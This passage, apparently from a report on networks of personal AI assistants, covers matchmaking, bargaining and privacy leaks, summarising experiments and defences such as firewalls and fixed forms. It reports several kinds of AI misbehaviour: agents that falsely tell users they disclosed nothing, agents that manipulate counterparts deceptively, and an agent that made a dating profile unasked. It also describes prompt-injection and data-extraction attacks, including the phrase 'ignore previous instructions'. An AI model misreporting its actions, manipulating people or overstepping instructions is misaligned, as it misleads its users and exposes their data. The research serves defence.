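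Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish and live music. Her agent searched a catalogue, questioned businesses, received offers and paid. If the purchase met every requirement, the customer gained its value to her minus the price. Otherwise, she lost what she paid.

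When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse when the agents had to write their own search queries, although the leading commercial models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored features such as parking. Talking to the businesses therefore uncovered useful information, but much of the benefit depended on the researchers doing the search for the agents.

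Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and about 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses listed. They also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, while third offers almost never won. This tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, but even then the first offer was 4.5 times as likely to win as the third.

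These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search longer. A network could also compensate for the weakness with a rule that makes an assistant wait an hour and compare all the replies together, so that the quickest companion doesn't beat the most suitable one. Without such a rule, replying faster is an advantage that an operator could sell as a form of paid placement.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic tried the idea with real people and belongings. For *Project Deal* (2026), it gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each. Its model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy. Their agents then bargained for a week on the office's messaging system and made deals without human approval. Afterwards the employees met and swapped the goods.

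The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One employee's agent offered a day with her dog, another employee's agent accepted, and the outing took place. People would rarely find an offer like this by searching, because few would think to look for time with a colleague's dog.

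The trial shows that short interviews can support many acceptable trades, but not how many of those trades the network created, because there was no comparison group using an ordinary noticeboard. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat each other. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned, so a more detailed profile would have helped more than a better guess at his preferences.

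Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Clients' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they have gained as much as they could.

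### Whether clients act on a suggestion

Dating services with AI matchmakers offer some evidence about what happens next, although each is a single service rather than a network of separate assistants. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) reports that Amata, a New York company, says it arranges about 2,000 first dates a month. Users who accept a match buy a $20 "date token", and the app plans the evening. Anyone who cancels two dates in a row must wait for another match. The payment and the penalty probably do as much as the matching to get people to turn up. It is not known how many of the dates go well.

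Other users receive many suggestions but find no one they want. Urvashi Gormat, a marketer in Bengaluru, told Hindustan Times for its article *Cheat code* that she had not yet found her person, although Wavelength's AI companion had offered her over 30 profiles. She still enjoyed talking to it, so an assistant can keep a client's attention without finding her anyone. Karima Ben Abdelmalek, who runs the dating service happn, said in the same article that people now want to choose from three or four candidates rather than a buffet.

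Fate, a London start-up, offers users five candidates and asks for written reasons when they turn one down. According to the Russian site Gazeta.SPB's summary of a Guardian article, one user said these two rules made him choose more thoughtfully. He and another tester each had a second date planned after years of being single. Two satisfied testers are weak evidence, but limiting the number of candidates makes sense given the pair arithmetic. A client who has just rejected twenty poor suggestions will probably not read the twenty-first carefully, even if it is a good match.

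### Why honest profiles cannot be assumed

Profiles can be inaccurate, which the argument so far has not considered. The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting* describes a case on MoltMatch, a dating site where AI agents flirt on people's behalf. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, used OpenClaw, an assistant that people download and connect to a language model. He told it to join Moltbook, a message board for agents, and other platforms. Without being told to look for a partner, it made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

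Another profile, "June Wu", had nine matches and was the third most wanted on the site. Its photographs showed June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent, used no dating apps and had never agreed to appear. A professor in Hong Kong thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account. MoltMatch let agents only swipe, match, message and tip, but those limits did not prevent false identities. Checking who joins might have exposed "June Wu", but it would not have corrected Luo's profile, which belonged to a real person.

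Businesses also have reasons to lie. In another part of their experiment, Bansal and colleagues added fake awards and customer praise to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more. When a dishonest business used instructions disguised as system messages, these three models often sent it all their payments.

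Ordinary, honest people have a subtler reason to misreport. Suppose the man at Gokarna wants to sell the woman a used surfboard. The lowest price he would accept (his cost) and the most she would pay (her value) are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and neither knows the other's figure. Each assistant gives a mediator one price. If her offer is at least as high as his asking price, she buys the board at the midpoint of the two prices.

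If both reported truthfully, he would sell her the board whenever it was worth more to her than to him. But each gains by misreporting slightly. If she lowers her offer by $10, she saves $5 on every sale that still goes through, and while the reduction is small, she loses only sales from which she would have gained almost nothing. He has the same reason to ask for more.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, calculated what a buyer and a seller would bid when neither knows what the item is worth to the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own. The offer reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. If 1 stands for $1,000 and the board is worth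 $500 to her and $300 to him, she offers $417 and he asks for $450. They make no sale, although each would have gained $100 at a price of $400.

A gain of size *d* = *v* − *c* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain under full honesty is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In equilibrium the integral starts at 1/4, so the average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. The lost trades are the less valuable ones, but without them sales happen only 28% of the time instead of 50%.

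Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediation rule does better in this case if both sides can walk away and nobody subsidises the trade. A network could avoid this limit only by making misreporting impossible, for instance by admitting only assistants that provably pass on their clients' true figures, but many clients would then prefer an assistant that bargains for them.

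Bargaining hard may not always help. In Anthropic's market, people who told their agents to negotiate aggressively didn't get measurably better prices once their higher asking prices were taken into account. But the participants were colleagues trading small items, and the loss in the model comes from quiet exaggeration rather than an aggressive tone.

Introductions rarely involve a price, but the same temptation exists. The man may call himself an intermediate surfer when he is a beginner, because he would lose a pleasant companion by telling the truth. An assistant that has read his messages about falling off the board can tell that the claim is false. Whether it corrects him depends on whether it treats his self-description as a statement of fact or an instruction. The other person's assistant should treat the claim as unproven and prefer facts it can check, such as a booking or confirmation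 from a mutual friend.

### What a small network can offer

The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the membership, so a new network with few members has almost no worthwhile pairs. If 1 pair in 100,000 is worthwhile, a network of 100 clients has 4,950 pairs and about a 5% chance of containing a good one. A network of 1,000 clients would have about five good pairs. The average client would have one only once membership reached about 100,000. The 14 assistants at Dorothy Chang's dinner formed 91 pairs, so there was little reason to expect a good match, even though her guests had more in common than random strangers.

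Early members may well leave before enough others join. A start-up can reduce this problem by recruiting people who want similar things, as the sketch of a wish registry proposes. If 200 people all want surfing companions and 1 pair in 500 would suit each other, the group contains about 40 good pairs. But such a group will rarely introduce anyone to a future business partner. A vendor with millions of clients can skip this stage, which gives Meta a considerable advantage if it connects its Muses.

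Personalisation needs far fewer people. Suppose each of the woman's friends has a 2% chance of having taken surfing lessons at Gokarna. If she can ask the assistants of 50 friends, the chance that at least one has taken them is about 64%, and with ten friends it is about 18%. Mistakes also do less harm, because she can dismiss an irrelevant tip in a few seconds, while a bad introduction wastes an evening for two people.

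Her assistant still has to interpret the advice. One friend may have had a bad instructor during a good week, and a wave that an expert calls gentle might frighten a beginner. The assistant can adjust for the difference in skill if it knows both the friend's level and hers, which it can't do with an average of strangers' ratings. For facts that are the same for everyone, such as opening hours, it should rely on the school's own page.

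The trials by Microsoft and Anthropic tested matching and trade, so they offer little direct support for this benefit. Its value also depends on what friends are willing to let their assistants share. The friend who could best advise the woman may have surfed at Gokarna after her own shoulder operation and told hardly anyone about it.

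## How information about a client leaks

An assistant has to tell others something about its client to find her a surfing companion. We therefore need a standard other than secrecy to judge whether it has protected her privacy.

In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Patients expect a family doctor to send their records to a specialist, but not to their employer. Five features of a flow matter: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of these can turn a proper disclosure into a leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that an agent may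 have technical permission to share a fact and still be wrong to share it.

### An allergy that reaches an insurer

Suppose a friend invites the woman to dinner. His assistant asks hers what she can't eat, and hers replies that she has a severe nut allergy. Nobody has stated any terms, but everyone understands that the host will use the answer to plan the meal. Almost anyone would accept this flow of information, and withholding it could kill her.

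The host's assistant saves the allergy in its notes. In spring he plans a group holiday and asks his assistant for travel insurance quotes. The form has a field for each traveller's medical conditions, so the assistant enters the allergy. The information and the person it concerns are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. An insurer may use the information to raise her premium. By Nissenbaum's standard this is leakage, even though the fact was true, the host learned it honestly and nobody broke into any system.

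It is hard to say what either assistant should have done differently. The woman's assistant could have asked for a meal without nuts or traces of nuts and left out the diagnosis, but any cook would guess the reason. It could have told the host's assistant to use the answer only for the dinner, but it had no way to check that this was followed. The host's assistant was carrying out a reasonable request, and the woman might have lost her insurance cover if it had left the allergy off the form. The problem was that someone else decided to disclose the allergy for her. If she had filled in the form herself, the insurer would have received the same fact properly.

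The case also exposes a weakness in contextual integrity, which depends on settled norms. Norms about what a doctor may pass on developed over generations, but none exist yet for what an assistant may remember after a dinner party. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up medical information before recommending a restaurant. Some clients would be grateful for this, and others would be uncomfortable with it. Where norms are unsettled, the assistant has to predict what its own client would accept.

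Models have been worse than people at judging which information is private. In the first version of *MAGPIE*, a test of privacy in conversations between agents, four models mistook private information for shareable information in 35.2% of cases on average, compared with 10.2% for people (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025).

### Saying too much

An assistant leaks most simply by answering more than the question requires, such as by naming the hospital its client is visiting when it only had to say that the client was busy. Developers train models to be helpful and thorough, which probably encourages this. In a negotiation, an assistant also has a reason to reveal a private fact, because that fact is often the most persuasive argument.

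The newest version of *MAGPIE*, by Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), tests this in 200 simulated negotiations, each among three to seven agents acting for different parties with their own interests and secrets. Of the experiments described here, it is the closest to a network of different people's assistants. In one scenario, a power company, a solar company, an environmental group and a public commissioner negotiate a plan to connect renewable energy to the grid. A confidentiality agreement forbids the commissioner's agent to mention a data centre, but the agent told the power company's agent in a private message that a new "mega project" was coming.

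The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In one set of runs, the researchers told each agent which facts were secret and the penalty for disclosing them. In the other, each agent had to work out what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether it could infer each secret, in full or in part.

| Model | Secrets leaked when the agent had to judge | Secrets leaked when told what was secret | Of these, disclosed in full |
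|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

All three columns are percentages of all the secrets the agents held. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's 35.1% as the result for the runs with explicit instructions, but the detailed results show 25.0% for those runs.

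Instructions helped only modestly, and most of the leaks were hints. For example, an agent might say that a project's success would help its client's finances, when the secret was that the client expected a personal payment. A listener with some background knowledge may be able to work out the secret from that hint.

The leaks seldom led to an agreement. Without explicit instructions, GPT-4's agents all accepted the same proposal in 13.5% of negotiations and GPT-5's in 5.3%, while those of Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Still, proposals tended to meet more of the requirements when the agents had leaked more. The researchers had designed the scenarios so that the secrets bear directly on the task and a solution exists if everyone knows them. Finding a surfing companion is easier, since her assistant can find a good match without mentioning her operation. The leak rates are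 therefore more relevant to bargaining over a flat or a salary than to a simple introduction.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied agents in a single system, where a coordinator divides a task among workers. Its 1,000 scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents hold 29 private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis or social security number, but need only three of them. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recorded the agents' messages to each other and their final answers to the user.

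Dividing work among several agents reduced leaks in the final answer, but private facts leaked far more often in the hidden messages between agents. The final answer disclosed an unnecessary private fact in 27.2% of runs with several agents, compared with 43.2% with a single agent. The messages between agents disclosed one in 68.8% of the multi-agent runs, and their shared memory did in 46.7%. In one healthcare system studied, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a faultless appointment confirmation.

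These figures use a strict standard, in which one unnecessary fact is enough to count a run as a leak, and half the scenarios include an attack. A message that stays inside one clinic's software also does less damage than one sent to a stranger, though it can still reach the wrong person. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several people share a system, one user's information can reach another through messages or common memory. On a network between clients, every message between agents leaves its owner's control. A client who reads only her assistant's summary of an exchange may miss leaks in the messages themselves.

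An assistant may also be less careful because its counterpart is software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), by the same researchers, tested four models by giving them private records, a data policy and a request for information. One sentence described the recipient as either a human user or an automated agent. In plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of responses to the supposed human and 94.8% of responses to the supposed agent. When the models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs exchange, the gap almost disappeared (82.6% against 83.1%).

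A follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that a technical setting may increase disclosure more than a non-human recipient does. The model disclosed an average of 4.2 private facts to an ordinary human user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to distinguish from chance. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 found no reliable effect, although that model had shown the largest gap in the main experiment. All of these experiments only described the recipient in the prompt and involved no second agent. If the effect is real, it would always apply to an assistant on a network.

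### Persistent and deceptive questions

So far the assistant has volunteered the information, but a counterpart can also set out to get it. He might invent a purpose, such as claiming that a boat operator needs a list of the client's recent injuries for safety reasons. If the claim were true, the norms of a boat trip would make this disclosure proper, and her assistant can't easily check. He might also claim to be her friend, or hide an instruction in a message in the hope that her assistant will treat it as coming from her.

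A counterpart can also keep asking. Suppose an assistant correctly refuses an improper question 95% of the time. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. The chance is lower if the assistant refuses every version of the question on principle, and higher if the questioner learns from each refusal how to phrase the next attempt.

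Assistants appear to leak much more under pressure. The high rates in *The Interlocutor Effect* come from direct requests for personal data and attempts to extract it in several steps. In a separate evaluation without adversarial requests, El Yagoubi and colleagues measured leakage of 12%. Comparing these results does not isolate the effect of pressure.

Counterparts may apply pressure even when nobody has told them to attack. *MAGPIE*, by Juneja and colleagues, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence another party by deceptive or indirect means. In its runs without explicit privacy instructions, agents based on GPT-4 used manipulation in 87.8% of cases, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, 38.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.0% for GPT-5. Agents based on GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had often given away much of their private information by the second or third round,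 so limiting a conversation to a few messages would often have come too late for them. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick held out longer.

An attacker can obtain a secret without direct contact with the assistant that holds it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues placed private facts in one agent's memory and had an attacking agent try to extract them over several rounds of group conversation. They describe the pattern of connections between the agents as a fundamental determinant of how much leaks. If the woman's assistant has shared her information with its neighbour, an assistant two steps away that shares information freely could also leak it.

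### Answers that are harmless one at a time

An assistant can refuse every sensitive question and still reveal who its client is. Suppose a network has 10,000 members who appear under pseudonyms. Someone asks the assistant behind one pseudonym whether its client is free in the third week of December, surfs at an intermediate level, works in finance and lives in the north of the city. If each of these is true of one member in ten, independently of the others, then on average only one member in 10,000 fits all four.

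The first answer leaves 1,000 candidates, the second 100 and the third ten. After the fourth, the expected number is

10,000 × (1/10)⁴ = 1.

No single answer excluded more than nine-tenths of the members, but together they narrow the field to about one person. The asker can't be certain it is her, because another member might fit by chance. If the woman fits, the probability that none of the other 9,999 members does is (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. A fifth answer of the same kind raises it to about 90%. The asker can then link everything her assistant has ever disclosed under the pseudonym to her name.

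Real traits overlap, so it takes more answers to identify a client than it would if traits were independent. If most members who work in finance also live in the north of the city, learning that a client lives there adds little once it is known that they work in finance. Rare traits reduce the number of answers needed. An answer true of one member in 1,000, such as having had a particular operation, narrows the field as much as three independent answers that are each true of one member in ten.

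The same method can find a number. If the woman's budget is a whole number of dollars below 1,000, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it exactly, since each answer halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An assistant that would never state the budget may still say whether a particular hotel is too expensive.

The asker can also spread the questions across several assistants, so that none of them sees the pattern. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call this compositional privacy leakage. In their example, one agent has John's customer number, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims data. John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. An attacker who questions all three agents can infer that he is privately worried about his heart, which none of them had on record.

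The study used 119 scenarios in which agents held separate tables of this kind, with both harmless and sensitive combinations. The attacking model, Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one after another. When the defending agents only reasoned about each question before answering, the attacker inferred the sensitive fact in more than 60% of cases. Defenders based on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Defences that took account of the asker's aims or other agents' answers blocked far more, but also interfered with some harmless requests.

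These agents resembled departments with separate databases more than assistants with different clients. The researchers also gave the attacker a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so the results are close to a worst case for the defenders. A real attacker would have to discover that the three tables existed and could be combined. On a network of friends, though, someone who knows the group already has a good idea which assistant to ask about what.

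### Choices that reveal a trait

Suppose a surf school's assistant offers three lessons: one for beginners, one for people returning after an injury, and one open to everybody. If a client's assistant books the lesson for people returning after an injury, it discloses her injury even if it never mentions it. Refusals can be just as revealing. If an assistant answers "no" whenever a client isn't pregnant and declines to comment whenever she is, anyone who compares its replies can infer that declining means "yes".

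*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reveal secrets through their choices. The tests used a single browser agent that visited two websites for its user, so no other person's assistant was involved. The user told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details. The first site contained a private fact about the user, such as membership of a trade union. The second offered several ways to complete a task. One option matched the secret, such as registering for an event through that union, while another worked equally well and revealed nothing.

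The researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had seen a secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions and the neutral option in 31.2%. Agents that had not visited the first site chose the neutral option in 87.2%. The researchers changed the secret from run to run and shuffled the options, which largely rules out a fixed preference for one name or position.

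In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote a note to itself that it must not share what it had learned. It revealed the secret anyway in 56.7% of those sessions. In one case, Claude opened a help page for the user's subscription plan and explained that it had used the plan's name only "internally" to find the right page, but the second website's log recorded which page it had opened.

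Agents also falsely reassured users. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which the secret leaked, the agent stated in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information. These agents seem to have counted only what they wrote as disclosure. A client who relies on her assistant's account of an exchange may therefore wrongly believe that her information stayed private.

Some secrets leaked far more than others. The researchers measured how much more often agents chose a given option when they had the secret than when they didn't. The difference averaged 83 percentage points for facts such as occupation, subscription plan or a confidential assignment, between 54 and 58 points for sensitive affiliations, reading interests and sources of credit, and only about 3 points for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. Models may have learned to protect information that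 looks like an account but not information that looks like a preference. Leakage was also higher when the agent had needed the secret for its first task (71 points on average) than when it had merely come across it (32 points).

The disclosure in this experiment didn't benefit the user, because the neutral option was just as good. On a real network the matching option will often be better. A woman with a healing shoulder may want the lesson for people returning after an injury and be content for the school to know why. The 61.1% therefore isn't an estimate of harmful choices in everyday use, and the test used simple websites the researchers had built. But the problem extends beyond this experiment. Shahriar and colleagues cite *SPILLage* (Roh, 2026) as finding that web agents overshare about five times as much through their actions as through the text they type.

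### Who contacted whom

Encryption hides what two assistants write to each other, but not the metadata, such as who contacts whom and when, which can also reveal information about a client. For example, an assistant that contacts a surveyor, a mortgage broker and a removal firm within a week probably has a client who is moving house.

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) tested how much an observer can work out in this way. No public collection of real traffic between agents existed, so Dangol simulated the traffic and checked its realism against a small recording of genuine A2A messages. Each simulated task belonged to one of eight types and involved a series of requests to agents with different skills. The observer saw the time, size and direction of each message, with meaningless identifiers in place of the agents' names.

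A program trained on these traces identified the type of task correctly 99% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After seeing only the first tenth of a task, it was right 70% of the time. An observer who ran the directory was right 100% of the time, because each search included the skill the agent was looking for.

An observer who recognises a task's type early has time to act. Dangol also simulated an observer who could interfere with only a limited number of tasks and wanted to pick those of one type. By choosing after the first fifth of each task, the observer gained about 90% of the advantage that perfect knowledge would have given over a random choice. Similarly, an estate agent might approach a client with a low offer before she has told anyone that she wants to sell.

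The simulation shows that encrypted traffic can reveal a task, but the exact figures depend on how Dangol built it. Each type of task had its own typical mix and order of requests, which the program could recognise. The simulation also had no personal assistants acting for different people. Two assistants that exchange six short messages about dates in December leave a much fainter pattern than a business process with many stages. But a client's exchanges add up over a year, and a lasting address links them all to her.

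### The Moltbook exposure

Even if an assistant is careful, its messages can leak when the operator stores them badly. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that it had found Moltbook's database open to outsiders. The database contained private messages between agents, their owners' email addresses and more than a million login credentials. Anyone with one of these credentials could have posted as the agent it belonged to. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

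The agents' owners had accepted that posts on an open board would be public, but they had no reason to expect that of private messages. Exposing those messages therefore broke the norms of the setting, even where the content was trivial. The credentials may have been the greater danger. On a network that finds companions or business partners, a thief with the woman's credential could question her friends' assistants, which would answer as if she had asked.

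The Moltbook exposure also shows how small leaks accumulate. An assistant that says slightly too much in one conversation reveals it to one counterpart. But if the operator keeps every conversation, a single fault exposes all these small leaks at once, and whoever finds them can combine them, which is how the woman was identified among 10,000 members. We do not know how many people copied the data before Wiz reported the fault.

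### People who never joined

The woman's friends, colleagues and relatives appear throughout her email, calendar and photographs, but unlike her, they didn't choose the assistant or decide what to tell it. Suppose a friend writes to the man at Gokarna that he can't travel on Thursday because of his chemotherapy. When another assistant asks about Thursday, the man's assistant might explain that the man is free because his friend is having treatment. Even if the man agreed to share his own plans, he had no right to agree on his friend's behalf.

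A network needs few members before it covers most people in this way. Suppose 1 person in 40 has a personal assistant, which is roughly Muse's share of the population of the United States and Canada by Meta's count in October. If someone without an assistant corresponds with 50 people, and each of them is equally likely to have one, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (39/40)⁵⁰ ≈ 72%.

With 150 correspondents, it is about 98%. Users tend to know each other, so the true figures are lower for people outside those circles. Even so, declining to join does little to protect anyone who writes to other people.

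Assistants can also combine what several members know about an outsider. One assistant may have his address, another the date of his divorce, and a third an old message about his debts. In the example by Patil and colleagues, John is an outsider because he takes no part in the conversation that exposes his worry about his heart. The patients and customers whose records appear in the scenarios of *AgentLeak* are also outsiders. *MAGPIE* tells us less about outsiders because it scores the secrets of parties represented by an agent.

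An outsider is also poorly placed to correct a mistake. A landlord's assistant might ask the network whether anyone knows a man who has applied for a flat. A former flatmate's assistant finds an angry email from two years ago and reports that he didn't pay his share of the rent, when in fact he paid it in cash a week after the email. If he had an assistant on the network, it might have learned of the question and sent a receipt. Instead, he receives a polite refusal and never finds out why. Data protection law may give him a right to see and correct what others hold about him, but he can hardly use that right if he doesn't know the assistants discussed him.

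The harm can go further than a wrong fact. June Chong had no part in MoltMatch, yet other people's agents there were choosing a profile that showed her face. An identity check on members might have caught that profile, but it would not help the man who wanted the flat, because the flatmate was a genuine member whose assistant quoted a genuine email.

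## Controls on what an assistant discloses

Suppose the woman and the man who will both be at Gokarna in December want a video call before they book anything, and their assistants have to find a time next week. There are ten possible slots, a morning and an afternoon on each weekday. She can't do Tuesday or Thursday afternoon because she has physiotherapy for her shoulder at a hospital.

If her assistant explains this in free text, the man learns about her treatment, which he doesn't need to know to arrange a call. If it sends a list marking each of the ten slots as free or busy, he sees her availability for the whole week but not the reason for it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so a list carries up to 10 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) If the assistant names a single slot that suits them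 both, its answer is one of ten possibilities and carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

A careless choice of slot can still reveal more than necessary. Suppose the man will accept any time, and each slot has an even chance of being free, independently of the others. An assistant that always names the earliest free slot also reveals that its client is busy in every earlier one, so its answer gives away about 2 bits on average. Picking a free slot at random gives away only about 1.1 bits. Bits measure how much someone learns but not the harm, which can be serious even for a single bit, such as whether the woman is having hospital treatment.

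### How repeated requests recover the whole list

The limit of 3.3 bits applies to one answer. If the man says the slot no longer suits him, her assistant will offer another. She has eight free slots, so once her assistant has offered all eight and says it has no more, he knows her entire list. He can also claim to be free at only one time, which turns each request into a yes-or-no question. Ten such requests reveal the whole list, and two are enough to test Tuesday and Thursday afternoons. If he postpones the call for several weeks and finds the same two afternoons taken each time, he may guess that she is having a course of treatment.

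A limit on how many bits the assistant may disclose helps less than one might expect. With a limit of 7 bits, the assistant could offer two slots at up to 3.3 bits each, but it could also answer seven yes-or-no questions, which would reveal whether its client is free in seven of the ten slots. A cruder rule works better here. The assistant offers at most two slots, then refers the request to its client. This rule will sometimes interrupt the client when an honest requester just has a full calendar, and it fails if the requester can ask again from another account.

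### Telling the assistant what to keep secret

The easiest control to add is a line in the assistant's instructions, such as "never mention health". In the negotiation tests described earlier, GPT-5 agents still leaked a quarter of their secrets even when the researchers told them exactly which facts to protect. Banning certain words also doesn't stop an assistant from revealing the same information through patterns. It may avoid the word "physiotherapy" but still report that its client is busy every Tuesday and Thursday afternoon until Christmas.

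More elaborate instructions lead agents to refuse more sensitive questions, but also to fail at more harmless tasks. Patil and colleagues tested this in the experiment on questions that are harmless individually, by telling the defending agents to consider what the questioner might be trying to find out. The agents then refused 89% to 97% of the sensitive questions, far more than when they only reasoned step by step. Their success rate on harmless tasks was 53% to 62%, down from roughly 65% to 76% with simpler instructions.

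A voting method interfered less with harmless tasks, 66% to 70% of which still succeeded. The agents pooled their records of past questions and refused to answer if any one of them voted against it. This blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions. On a network of friends, however, pooling records would let the assistants of a client's friends tell each other who has been asking about her.

### Giving the assistant only what the task needs

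Data minimisation, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe as a governing principle of data protection law, means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. For the call, the woman's calendar program could give her assistant ten "free" or "busy" marks without the titles of her appointments, so the assistant could not reveal the word "physiotherapy", whatever the man asked.

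It is hard to decide in advance what a task needs. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In the tests, an assistant talked to a service provider's agent to plan a trip, look for property or buy insurance. Across 864 different attacks, that agent tried to extract private facts or steer the assistant's decisions.

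One method, adapted from an earlier system called AirGapAgent, used a language model to judge whether each item of personal data was relevant to the task. The assistant received either the whole item or nothing. When GPT-5 planned trips for two of the invented clients, 67.3% of attempts to extract a private fact succeeded. Attempts to extract facts unrelated to the trip succeeded 64.6% of the time, presumably because the filter worked from a broad description of the trip and let many of those facts through. The comparison covered only the attacks, not how well the assistant planned the trip.

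The other method makes the data coarser. A home address becomes a region, an age becomes "adult", and "physiotherapy, Tuesday, 2 p.m." would become "busy on Tuesday afternoon". A language model applies written rules to the data before the assistant sees the data. This model never reads the counterpart's messages, so the counterpart cannot persuade it to ignore the rules. Across four invented clients, this method cut successful extraction from 88.5% to 29.3%, and the assistant covered slightly more of what each trip required.

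### Fixed forms and firewalls between agents

A fixed form is a message with a closed list of fields, each of which accepts only certain values. The form for the call might have a single field with ten permitted time slots. The woman's assistant would have no place to write the reason, whatever the man's assistant argues.

Abdelnabi and colleagues call their coarsening step a firewall, after the programs that control traffic into and out of a computer network. They added a second firewall that converts incoming free text into a fixed form. A language model translates the message into fields, such as a price or a date. Ordinary software then deletes any field that isn't on the list of allowed fields and any value of the wrong type. It also replaces names with labels, so if a hotel calls itself "ignore previous instructions", the assistant sees only "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the language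 model, but the software check does not rely on the model's judgement.

Suppose the man's assistant writes that the call is urgent and demands to know why Tuesday is impossible. The woman's assistant receives only the proposed slot, because the converted message has no field for the urgency or the demand.

The table gives GPT-5's results in travel planning. The last column is the share of required parts that the plans covered while the other agent tried to extract private facts.

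| Protection | Private fact disclosed | Assistant manipulated | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Coarser data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed forms for incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

With both firewalls, three other models disclosed the private fact in 7% to 9% of attempts, down from between 28% and 67%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans became noticeably less complete, covering 86.7% of requirements instead of 90.5%. Results across all three kinds of task were somewhat worse, at 10.2% for GPT-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers wrote the rules using some clients' conversations, and the rules also worked for other clients.

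In most of the remaining leaks, the assistant gave more detail than necessary. For example, it might mention rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk activities" would have been enough. This could happen because the forms restricted only what the assistant received, and it still wrote its replies in free text. Requiring fixed forms in both directions would strictly limit what each reply could disclose.

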